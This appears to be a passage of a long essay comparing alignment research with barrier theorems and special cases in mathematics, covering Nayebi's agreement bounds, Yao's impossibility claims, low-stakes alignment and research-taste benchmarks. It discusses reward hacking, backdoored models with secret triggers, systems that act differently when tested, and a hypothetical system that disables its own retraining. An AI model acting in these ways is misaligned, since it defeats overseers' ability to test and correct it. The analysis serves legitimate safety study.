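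Suppose deleting a file is acceptable only if there is a backup and the owner has agreed. Alice knows there is a backup, and an AI system called Rob knows the owner has agreed. Each gives the other fact a probability of ½, so both start with an expected value of ½ for deleting the file. When Alice announces hers, Rob can infer that there is a backup, because otherwise she would have announced 0. His expected value rises to 1, and hers does too once he announces it.

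Alice and Rob agree quickly because they have the same prior. Aaronson proved in 2005 that when two agents have a common prior, the number of messages they need does not depend on the number of states. It is at most proportional to 1/(δε²), or about 1,000 messages if ε and δ are both 0.1. Nayebi drops the common prior, since we can't expect an AI system to start with the same beliefs as everyone it works with.

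The main lower bound then states that for some objectives and priors, the agents must exchange at least a constant times

MN² log(1/ε)

bits, even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. For 1,000 objectives, 10 agents and a tolerance of 1/1,024, this is 1,000 × 100 × 10, or a million bits, if we ignore the constant. That is only about 125 kilobytes. The bound becomes prohibitive when there are vastly more objectives. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a state, there are 2<sup>100</sup> states, and a separate objective for each would require more than 10<sup>30</sup> bits. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable.

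The number of states, D, can also raise the cost directly. Nayebi considers protocols in which the agents first establish a common prior and each bit changes the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a fixed factor. For these protocols the bound becomes

MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)),

where ν measures how far apart the priors are. With one objective, two agents, ν = ½ and 20 yes-or-no facts, this gives about 2 million bits. With 40 facts it gives about 2 trillion.

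Agents with limited computing power may have to learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. Detecting a difference of ν between two priors takes at least about 1/ν samples. Nayebi constructs priors for which ν is about e<sup>−D</sup>, where D is the number of states, so 100 states would require more than 10<sup>43</sup> samples. But objectives have values between 0 and 1, so the agents' overall expected values would differ by less than 10<sup>−43</sup>. That difference matters only if the tolerance is equally small or the objective gives enormous weight to the rare state, as it might for a catastrophe.

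For two agents with limited computing power, a common prior and a tolerance of ½, Nayebi estimates a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper bound for one protocol that makes the agents statistically hard to distinguish from perfect reasoners, so it doesn't show that agents need that many steps to agree.

### What the agreement bounds assume

Nayebi describes the framework as a best case, because real agents are less rational and may be dishonest. Assuming such ideal agents strengthens the negative conclusion, but the bounds are for worst-case objectives and priors, and nobody has shown that human values resemble the hard examples. For instance, if ten principles determine all 1,000 objectives, the agents can agree on the principles instead, and the main bound falls from a million bits to 10,000. Language models also learn from trillions of tokens of human writing,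 so many of the necessary bits may already be available with little extra work.

Agreement is not quite the same as alignment either. The criterion requires every pair of agents to agree on every objective, but an AI system might be safe without this if it defers to people when they disagree. But the agents would meet the criterion if the AI system persuaded the humans to adopt its view.

In a January 2026 talk about the paper, Nayebi recommended choosing a small set of objectives for each setting, or a small set that nearly everyone accepts, such as keeping AI systems under human control. A follow-up paper proposes such a set for corrigibility, meaning that a system lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi also recommends focusing tests on the states where failures would be most dangerous, and using long interactions rather than single questions, because covering a large state space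 uniformly is impractical.

This advice is sensible even if human values are easier to communicate than the worst case. The paper's claim that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" is less well supported. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted. The bounds show that limited sampling can miss rare states, but not that a trained system will exploit them.

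### The Alignment Trap

Yao makes the much stronger claim that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. One supporting result is that verifying safety is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in coNP.

The proof starts with a logical formula in m variables. We build a policy (a rule that maps each input to an output) that behaves safely on an m-bit input if the input makes the formula true, and unsafely otherwise. The policy is safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true. Deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete, so a fast method for verifying every such policy would solve every problem in coNP quickly. Verification is in coNP because a single unsafe input proves a policy unsafe.

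The result also holds when a small error rate is allowed. A formula that is not always true fails on at least one of the 2<sup>m</sup> inputs, so the proof works for any tolerance below 2<sup>−m</sup>. Yao argues that high-impact systems need an error rate of at most one in a billion and that this falls within the hard range for any sufficiently complex system. But the range shrinks as m grows. It includes one in a billion only for inputs of up to 29 bits, and a computer can test all of these, at most 537 million, one by one. For longer inputs, three billion random tests would have about a 95% chance of catching an error in any policy with an error rate of at least one in a billion.

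Yao replies to such objections that a highly capable system may seek out the rare inputs on which it fails, so good average performance is not enough. This is a strong reason to care about the worst input, but the hardness result is about the worst policy. It leaves open whether developers could train a policy that is both safe on every input and easy to verify, just as Rice's theorem does not rule out programs that come with proofs. The reply is stronger if a misaligned system or a malicious developer can choose the policy, because either could deliberately make it hard to verify. Developers could still refuse to use any policy they cannot verify, but they might have to give up a lot of capability.

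Yao also counts safe policies. There are 2<sup>2^m</sup> yes-or-no functions of m bits. If exactly one of them is safe, the safe fraction is 1 in 65,536 for m = 4 and about 1 in 4 billion for m = 5. (Yao's formal definition makes m the number of inputs, which would give only 2<sup>m</sup> functions, so the count works only if m is the number of bits.)

The count depends on the assumption that only one function is safe. If m is 4, and answering yes is dangerous on two of the 16 inputs and harmless on the rest, then a quarter of all functions are safe. Even if only one function is safe, counting doesn't show that it is hard to find. Parity is also one function among 2<sup>2^m</sup>, but it is easy to program, because programmers don't choose functions at random.

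Another of Yao's theorems is that safe networks have measure zero, so a network with random weights would have no chance of being safe. In the proof, Yao claims that an arbitrarily small change to the weights can make any safe network unsafe. But Yao also assumes that the margin of safety changes continuously with the weights, which implies that a network with margin to spare stays safe under small enough changes. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies met a tolerance of 1%.

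### Ruling out a family of methods

A barrier for alignment would have to rule out a family of techniques, as relativization rules out a family of proofs. Yao claims to prove that for any list of alignment techniques, there is a policy that none of them can align. This is false if the list includes a technique that replaces every policy with one that always refuses to act, because the result is always safe, though useless. The proof uses diagonalization to build a policy that does the opposite of what technique k produces from a certain safe policy. But it needed to consider what technique k produces from the new policy, which could be quite different.

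A simpler theorem in the same paper is more convincing. For any finite list of tests, some policy passes them all and then fails catastrophically on an input not on the list. A safe policy and an unsafe one would then give identical results on every test, so no method that relies only on those results can guarantee safety. Baker and colleagues used a similar idea when they hid a string in a place a program had not queried.

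This rules out an important family of methods, since developers rely heavily on behavioural tests. Nayebi's bound on sampling is similar, because it covers any protocol in which agents learn about each other's beliefs only through samples. Both results depend on treating a system as a black box, so they do not apply to interpretability or to the Alignment Research Center's attempts to estimate failure rates from a network's weights, much as the relativization barrier does not apply to arithmetization. Nor do they prevent random tests from showing that failures are probably rare.

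Methods for inspecting a model's internals may also face a barrier. Yao sketches an argument that someone could plant a backdoor with a secret trigger in a model, and that verifying the model would then require breaking a cryptographic code, even if someone had first modified the model with a technique that preserves its capabilities. Like the natural proofs barrier, this argument depends on cryptographic assumptions. But it concerns models deliberately built to be hard to check, and it is unclear whether ordinary training produces anything similar.

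Relativization itself limits one approach to alignment, in which a single powerful AI system proves its answers to a much weaker checker. IP = PSPACE suggests that this could work. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, points out that because this theorem does not relativize, it may fail when the checker has to consult human judgement as a black box. A person, like an ordinary oracle, has no answers at the extra points that arithmetization needs.

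Debate between two AI systems can avoid this problem. The debaters can repeatedly split a long argument in half and dispute one of the halves, until the judge has to settle only a single step. This works even if settling that step requires asking a human. The barrier therefore applies to one way of justifying trust in an AI system but not to a closely related one. As Nayebi notes, debate still requires the human's answers to be correct and unbiased. A later version of debate also limits the AI systems' computing power, which excludes problems whose solutions have no transcript short enough for people to check.

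### The P versus NP analogy

The complexity theorist Boaz Barak asked readers what to include in a graduate AI safety course at Harvard (Barak, *Call for suggestions—AI safety course*, 2025). One commenter suggested teaching barriers to alignment "in the sense of the natural proofs barrier", but admitted they would be much less crisp than in mathematics. For example, if developers get only one attempt at making a fully superhuman system safe, then no method that requires observing such a system first will work. However, that premise is a prediction about AI rather than a theorem.

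Another commenter wanted the course to cover the "Hard Part of Alignment", which is how to give a model the values one wants and be certain that they will last as it scales. Someone replied that this was like telling complexity theorists to work on the hard part of P versus NP. They rarely attack that problem directly, because barrier theorems block the direct approaches. Instead they work on problems such as circuit lower bounds and algebraic complexity, which may help them make progress. The respondent argued that many alignment researchers had similarly turned to smaller problems that might address part of the difficulty, after trying to solve value alignment directly and finding that they could not write down a solution.

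In a separate discussion of alignment research, a commenter objected that nobody has proved that particular approaches to alignment must fail, as theorists have done for some approaches to P versus NP. Researchers may have good informal reasons to think an approach is doomed, but those reasons can depend on assumptions about how AI systems will be built, so abandoning a direct approach because of them could be a mistake. Another participant argued that some researchers should try to prove that alignment is impossible, as Gödel proved that mathematics could not have the complete and consistent foundation people had hoped for. If everyone assumes that alignment has a solution, nobody will look for such a proof.

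The objection is right about the current theory. The results on black-box testing come closest to an exception, and they leave many direct approaches open. But the case for working on smaller problems doesn't depend entirely on barrier theorems. It is reasonable to set aside a problem we don't know how to begin, even if nobody has proved that the obvious methods fail.

The analogy is weakest on how to choose those smaller problems. Complexity theorists expected a proof of P ≠ NP through circuits to settle VP versus VNP too, and they knew from the barrier theorems which features a successful proof had to have. Alignment researchers have no comparable theorem connecting their smaller problems to the general one. The person who wanted the course to cover the hard part accepted much of the analogy, but replied that there were still no good resources that even stated clearly what the hard part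 is.

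## What separated the stepping stones from the dead ends

Alignment researchers have no theorem that connects their smaller problems to the general one, so they have to judge a special case by other signs. The mathematical cases suggest what to look for, because we know how most of them ended. The table compares them with the alignment cases, most of which are still open. It includes the higher dimensions of the Poincaré conjecture and the finite-field version of the Riemann hypothesis, which are analogues rather than special cases, because mathematicians hoped to learn from them in the same way.

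| Special case | Link to the general problem | Obstacle | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem for single exponents | None from one prime to another | Infinitely many primes remain | Dead end, though the final proof uses exponents 3 and 4 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes | None to the irregular primes | Exponents that divide the class number | Dead end for the theorem, but a source of basic tools |
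| Modularity of semistable elliptic curves | Proved reduction from Fermat's Last Theorem | None for Fermat; behaviour at the prime 3 for other curves | Stepping stone |
| Poincaré conjecture in dimensions five and up | Same statement in another dimension | Disks that cross themselves | Dead end for dimension three |
| Poincaré conjecture with positive Ricci curvature | Same flow from any starting metric | Singularities and collapse | Stepping stone |
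| P versus EXP by diagonalization | Hope of a better diagonal argument | Relativization | Dead end alone, useful with other methods |
| Constant-depth circuits | Plan to add depth and stronger gates | Natural proofs barrier, under a cryptographic assumption | No route to general circuits so far |
| Monotone circuits | Hope that NOT gates save little | NOT gates can save a great deal | Dead end for P versus NP |
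| Shallow algebraic circuits | Proved reduction from general circuits | Methods that also made easy polynomials look hard | Apparently little used in the 2026 proofs |
| VP versus VNP | Follows from a circuit proof of P ≠ NP | Full power of Boolean circuits | Solved, with disputed value for P versus NP |
| Measurable colourings of the plane | Reduction found 45 years later | Colourings that are not measurable | Stepping stone |
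| 2-to-2 constraints | Half of the unique games conjecture | Replacement constraints that contradict each other | Unclear |
| Riemann hypothesis over finite fields | Analogy | Whole numbers have no derivatives | Stepping stone |
| Low-stakes alignment | Half of a proposed split | Irreversible decisions | Open |
| Failure rates of random networks | Proposed base case of an induction | Structure that training creates | Open |
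| Induction heads in two-layer transformers | Search for the same heads in large models | MLP layers | Heads carried over, but reading the weights mostly did not |
| Toy model of superposition | Proposed explanation of polysemantic neurons | Related features in real data | Disputed |

The outcomes suggest five questions that a researcher can ask before anyone has solved the general problem. None of them sorts every row correctly.

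### Is there a proved reduction?

A reduction from the general problem shows what solving the special case would achieve. Wiles could spend years on semistable curves because Ribet had already proved that success would settle Fermat's Last Theorem. The reduction has to run from the general problem to the special case. A circuit proof of P ≠ NP would settle VP versus VNP, so VP versus VNP was a sensible warm-up, but that implication gives no way to get from VP versus VNP to P versus NP. The result on the special case must also be strong enough. Falconer ruled out measurable colourings of the plane with four colours, but the new theorem needed five to be ruled out.

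The work on shallow algebraic circuits is the best counterexample, since it shows that a reduction doesn't make the special case any easier to solve. Theorists had proved a reduction and had lower bounds right up to the threshold it required, but their methods couldn't get past that threshold. The eventual proofs of VP ≠ VNP apparently used a different approach.

The lack of a reduction is only weak evidence that a special case is a dead end. Hamilton had no reduction when he proved his theorem on positive curvature, and Falconer's special case had none for 45 years.

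### Where does the proof use the restriction?

Kummer and Hamilton could both say precisely what kept their arguments from covering the general case. Kummer's argument fails when the exponent divides the class number. Hamilton's needs positive curvature because, without it, part of the space may pinch off or collapse. Being able to name the obstacle therefore doesn't distinguish Hamilton's stepping stone from Kummer's dead end.

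It helps more to ask whether the bad case really occurs. The prime 37 divides the class number of its cyclotomic field, and infinitely many other primes are also irregular, so Fermat's Last Theorem needed a different argument for those exponents. In Ricci flow, Hamilton couldn't rule out collapse, but Perelman proved that it never happens in finite time. Necks do pinch off, but Hamilton already had a plan for cutting them.

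The finite-field proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a counterexample even to this sharper version. Whole numbers have no derivatives, and no later discovery could have changed that, but Alpöge and Claude found a substitute. An obstacle of this kind blocks one way of carrying out a step, but there may be other ways.

### Would the same argument prove something false?

Theorists can reject an argument without finding its faulty step by checking whether it would also apply where its conclusion is known to be false. This test takes little work and gives the firmest negative answers. Razborov's method gave a large lower bound on monotone circuits for the matching problem, which is easy for general circuits, so the same kind of bound for clique could not show that clique is hard for general circuits. Likewise, a relativizing proof of P ≠ NP would also hold relative to an oracle that makes P and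 NP equal, so no such proof can exist.

Passing the test means much less than failing it. Kummer's method passes for irregular primes because it proves nothing about them. Failing the test also rules out only the argument as a whole, not each of its parts. Diagonalization cannot separate P from NP by itself, but Williams combined it with a fast algorithm to prove a lower bound that avoids the known barriers, and both proofs of VP ≠ VNP use diagonalization.

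### Is the restricted object weaker in kind?

Some restrictions take away an ability rather than just making an object smaller. For example, a circuit without NOT gates has no counterpart to subtraction, and subtraction makes the matching problem easy. A lower bound for such circuits may therefore reflect only the missing ability. In safety testing, a model that isn't trying to fool its testers may likewise lack an ability that a deceptive model has.

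Measurable colourings are the best counterexample. On some circles, two colours are enough for an arbitrary colouring but not for a measurable one, yet the reduction still worked for the plane. When a special case differs in kind from the general one, that is a reason to look for a reduction before putting much work into the special case, but it does not show that no reduction exists.

### Does the result survive gradual loosening?

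Mathematicians extended Wiles's method from semistable curves to all elliptic curves over the rationals, and then to nearly all curves over many larger number systems. They also checked Fermat's Last Theorem one exponent at a time, for exponents up to four million, but this never produced an argument for the next exponent. The number of cases covered is therefore a poor measure of progress, and a better one is whether the same argument keeps working as its conditions are relaxed.

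Even that can mislead, because several successful steps don't rule out a barrier further on. Researchers extended lower bounds for constant-depth circuits from AND and OR gates to gates that count modulo a prime, using general arguments at each stage. Progress then stalled just short of the natural proofs barrier.

Alignment researchers can apply this test by trying a technique on larger models. The methods that Anthropic's automated researchers developed passed it. These researchers trained each target model for only about 30 minutes on a single GPU. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, so the gains didn't depend on having one that already behaved well. But the systems that matter most may differ from today's in more than size. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) cites whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models as an example of a question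 that is hard to turn into a task with a numerical score.

### Low-stakes alignment as a worked example

Paul Christiano's low-stakes problem assumes that no small set of decisions matters much, and that AI systems can't quickly seize control or corrupt their own training.

Nobody has proved a reduction from general alignment to low-stakes alignment. Christiano writes in *Low stakes alignment* that the low-stakes problem is definitely not harder than the original, but this is the easy direction, as with VP versus VNP. A useful reduction would prove that a low-stakes solution and a way to handle catastrophes together solve the general problem. Nobody can prove that until the catastrophe half is stated exactly.

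Fermat's Last Theorem is an exception to his further argument that anyone who gets stuck on a subproblem would probably have got stuck on the whole problem anyway. Mathematicians were stuck on the irregular primes for more than a century, but Wiles's proof works without distinguishing them from the regular ones.

Christiano splits the total loss into one loss per decision. This works whatever the stakes, because it follows from how he defines the utility of each decision. The low-stakes restriction matters when he bounds the sum of those losses by a multiple of ρk√T, where ρ is the largest possible loss from one decision, k is the delay before retraining and T is the number of decisions. The bound is useful only if people can tolerate the mistakes a system makes while it adapts.

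The obstacle is therefore an irreversible decision that a system makes before retraining can prevent it. In one respect, this is more like Hamilton's problem with collapse than Kummer's problem with irregular primes, because although nobody can yet rule out such decisions, someone might find a way to build systems that never make them.

The special case itself is still unproved because there is no proof for neural networks, a gap unrelated to the stakes. Christiano argues that if training can't find the best model, this hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so the right comparison is with the best model that training can find. He calls the argument for this version heuristic, but says the experiments he knows of broadly agree with the theory.

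Without the low-stakes assumption, the argument that constant retraining is enough would prove something false. A system could make 1,000 harmless decisions and then use the next one to disable its own retraining. Retraining on the first 1,000 might not prevent this, because they contain no mistake to correct. The low-stakes assumption excludes this system, which the argument would otherwise imply is safe.

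The restricted system is also partly weaker in kind. We can raise its maximum cost ρ gradually, but it lacks the ability to corrupt training, just as some circuits lack NOT gates. Raising only ρ weakens the guarantee smoothly, because the bound on the average loss per decision is proportional to ρk/√T. If ρ increases tenfold, keeping the same bound takes 100 times as many decisions.

The proposal's retraining argument is very probably a dead end for the general problem, because it deals with mistakes only after they happen. Its search for a good objective is more promising. Christiano expects such an objective to resemble the specification developers would need for adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. That is plausible, but the specification would have to be much more reliable than a low-stakes objective.

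A general solution seems somewhat more likely than not to use work on the low-stakes objective. This is a rough judgement that an exact statement of the catastrophe half of the problem could easily change. The commenter who considers the low-stakes problem more or less solved adds that many risk scenarios now depend more on a deceptive system making an abrupt, irreversible change. If so, most of the remaining danger lies in the catastrophe half, which the low-stakes restriction leaves out.

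### How well experts judge in advance

These tests still require judgement, and experts' record on famous problems, such as matrix multiplication, is mixed. The exponent ω is, roughly, the smallest number for which a computer can multiply two n × n matrices in about n<sup>ω</sup> steps. The usual method takes about n³ steps, and Strassen's takes about n<sup>2.81</sup>. The exponent can't be below 2, because writing down the answer already takes n² steps (*Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal*, Quanta Magazine, 2021).

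Aaronson recalls often hearing colleagues express "extreme confidence" over the decades that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 2. He was sceptical because he saw no strong argument either way. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent is 9/4, or 2.25. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), any arithmetic circuit for multiplying two n × n matrices needs at least n<sup>2.25</sup>/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 10,000, that is 500 million, compared with 100 million for n². The lower bound does not cover Boolean circuits, for which an exponent of 2 is still possible.

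Progress towards an exponent of 2 had been slow for years. The best known exponent was about 2.37286 when *Limits on Matrix Multiplication* (2018) raised the question of whether it was optimal, and by August 2026 it had fallen only to 2.37117. Barrier theorems gave one explanation. *Limits on the Universal Method for Matrix Multiplication* (Alman, 2021) proved that the known methods cannot get below 2.16805 when they start from the Coppersmith–Winograd tensors, a widely used family of algebraic objects. *Barriers for Fast Matrix Multiplication from Irreversibility* (Christandl, Vrana and Zuiddam, 2021) found further limits.

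These barrier theorems showed that particular methods could not prove that ω is 2. Someone who believed that ω was 2 could conclude that a new method was needed. But the theorems were equally consistent with ω being greater than 2, in which case no method would work, a possibility that is easy to forget.

When OpenAI lowered the exponent to 2.25 in October, Gasarch thought the number was "pretty enough" to be optimal, and he would have taken a month or so without improvement as a sign that it was. But it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. He compares this with trisecting an angle using a ruler and compass, which people long believed impossible before they had any idea how to prove it.

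Another expectation failed at the same time. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, Aaronson had once thought it plausible that the Fourier transform of N numbers requires about N log N steps. OpenAI proved that about N√log N linear gates are enough, and that this is essentially the best possible. If log N is 100, the new count is about a tenth of N log N.

Experts have also misjudged when a problem would be solved. Gasarch lists his own predictions about the unique games conjecture on the blog Computational Complexity. In 2006 he wrongly expected a proof by 2011. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which turned out to be right. But in January 2026 he thought it might take another 10 to 20 years, and the proof came that October.

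These predictions are about whether a statement is true or when someone will prove it, so they are only indirect evidence of how well experts can recognize a stepping stone. Experts seem to have done better when they examined a particular proof. Wiles correctly identified which condition his method really needed, and Hamilton knew which steps he had to complete, but Sipser and Fortnow were wrong when they extrapolated from an oracle to the real world. These are only a handful of cases, but they suggest that it is better to ask experts about specific steps than for general impressions of promise.

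*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well researchers and AI models judge AI safety proposals. A Claude model wrote the proposals. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

Before the discussion, researchers' preferences matched those of others only 53% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. Among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after the discussion, agreement rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, and estimated agreement on these pairs at 77%. That estimate therefore applies to fairly clear-cut cases, not to the typical choice between two proposals.

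The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and Baig and colleagues report that almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. A reader of *TASTE* objected in a comment that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 reasoned only briefly and had no web search.

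A more basic limitation is that the benchmark measures agreement among researchers, not whether the proposals later succeed. A similar test in 2025 might have rewarded a model for predicting that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* instead tests whether models can predict how quickly a paper will gather citations, which avoids relying on expert opinion. But this measure favors work that other researchers use soon, and the most famous application of Stepanov's finite-field argument came 57 years after the argument itself.

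AI models do much better when an experiment gives a score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight fixed research problems and had them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Sherburn estimates that the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computation as the best human expert to reach the same score. But the benchmark doesn't test choosing which problem to work on, which Sherburn includes in the definition of research taste. That choice matters most for recognizing a promising special case.

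### Limits of the analogy

Fermat's Last Theorem has an exact statement, so Ribet could prove that another conjecture implied it. Alignment has no agreed formal statement, so no one can yet prove a similar result about it. Researchers can prove one for a particular definition of alignment, but they would then have to argue separately that the definition captures what people want, and a computer can't check that argument the way it can check a proof.

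Mathematical objects also stay the same while people study them. Irregular primes did not become harder to handle because Kummer proved a theorem about regular ones. AI systems change with every round of training, and a capable system might behave differently because it knows how developers test it. A result that still holds after its assumptions have been relaxed several times may therefore be less reliable evidence in alignment than in number theory.

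A partial solution to alignment can be useful in itself. Kummer's theorem proved Fermat's Last Theorem for some exponents, such as 23, but not for others, such as 37, and nobody needed the partial result while the general proof was missing. By contrast, a training method that reduces deception in today's models helps people now, even if it has to be replaced later. If developers can use such methods to make AI systems more reliable research assistants, the methods might also help someone find the general solution without becoming part of it.

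Alignment may also have a deadline. Mathematicians lost little by waiting 45 years for a reduction to measurable colourings, but an alignment method that arrives after a catastrophe is too late. A short deadline favours special cases that are useful immediately over those that might lead to a general solution only much later. AI may shorten the wait, as it did for many mathematical problems in 2026, but it has so far helped most where a computer can check or score the result.

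Finally, famous solved problems are a biased sample. Historians notice the special cases that led to a successful proof, while many failed approaches to less famous problems are forgotten. OpenAI's October release has a similar bias, because it leaves out the many problems the model failed to solve. Stepping stones therefore probably make up a larger share of the cases in the table than of all the special cases researchers try.
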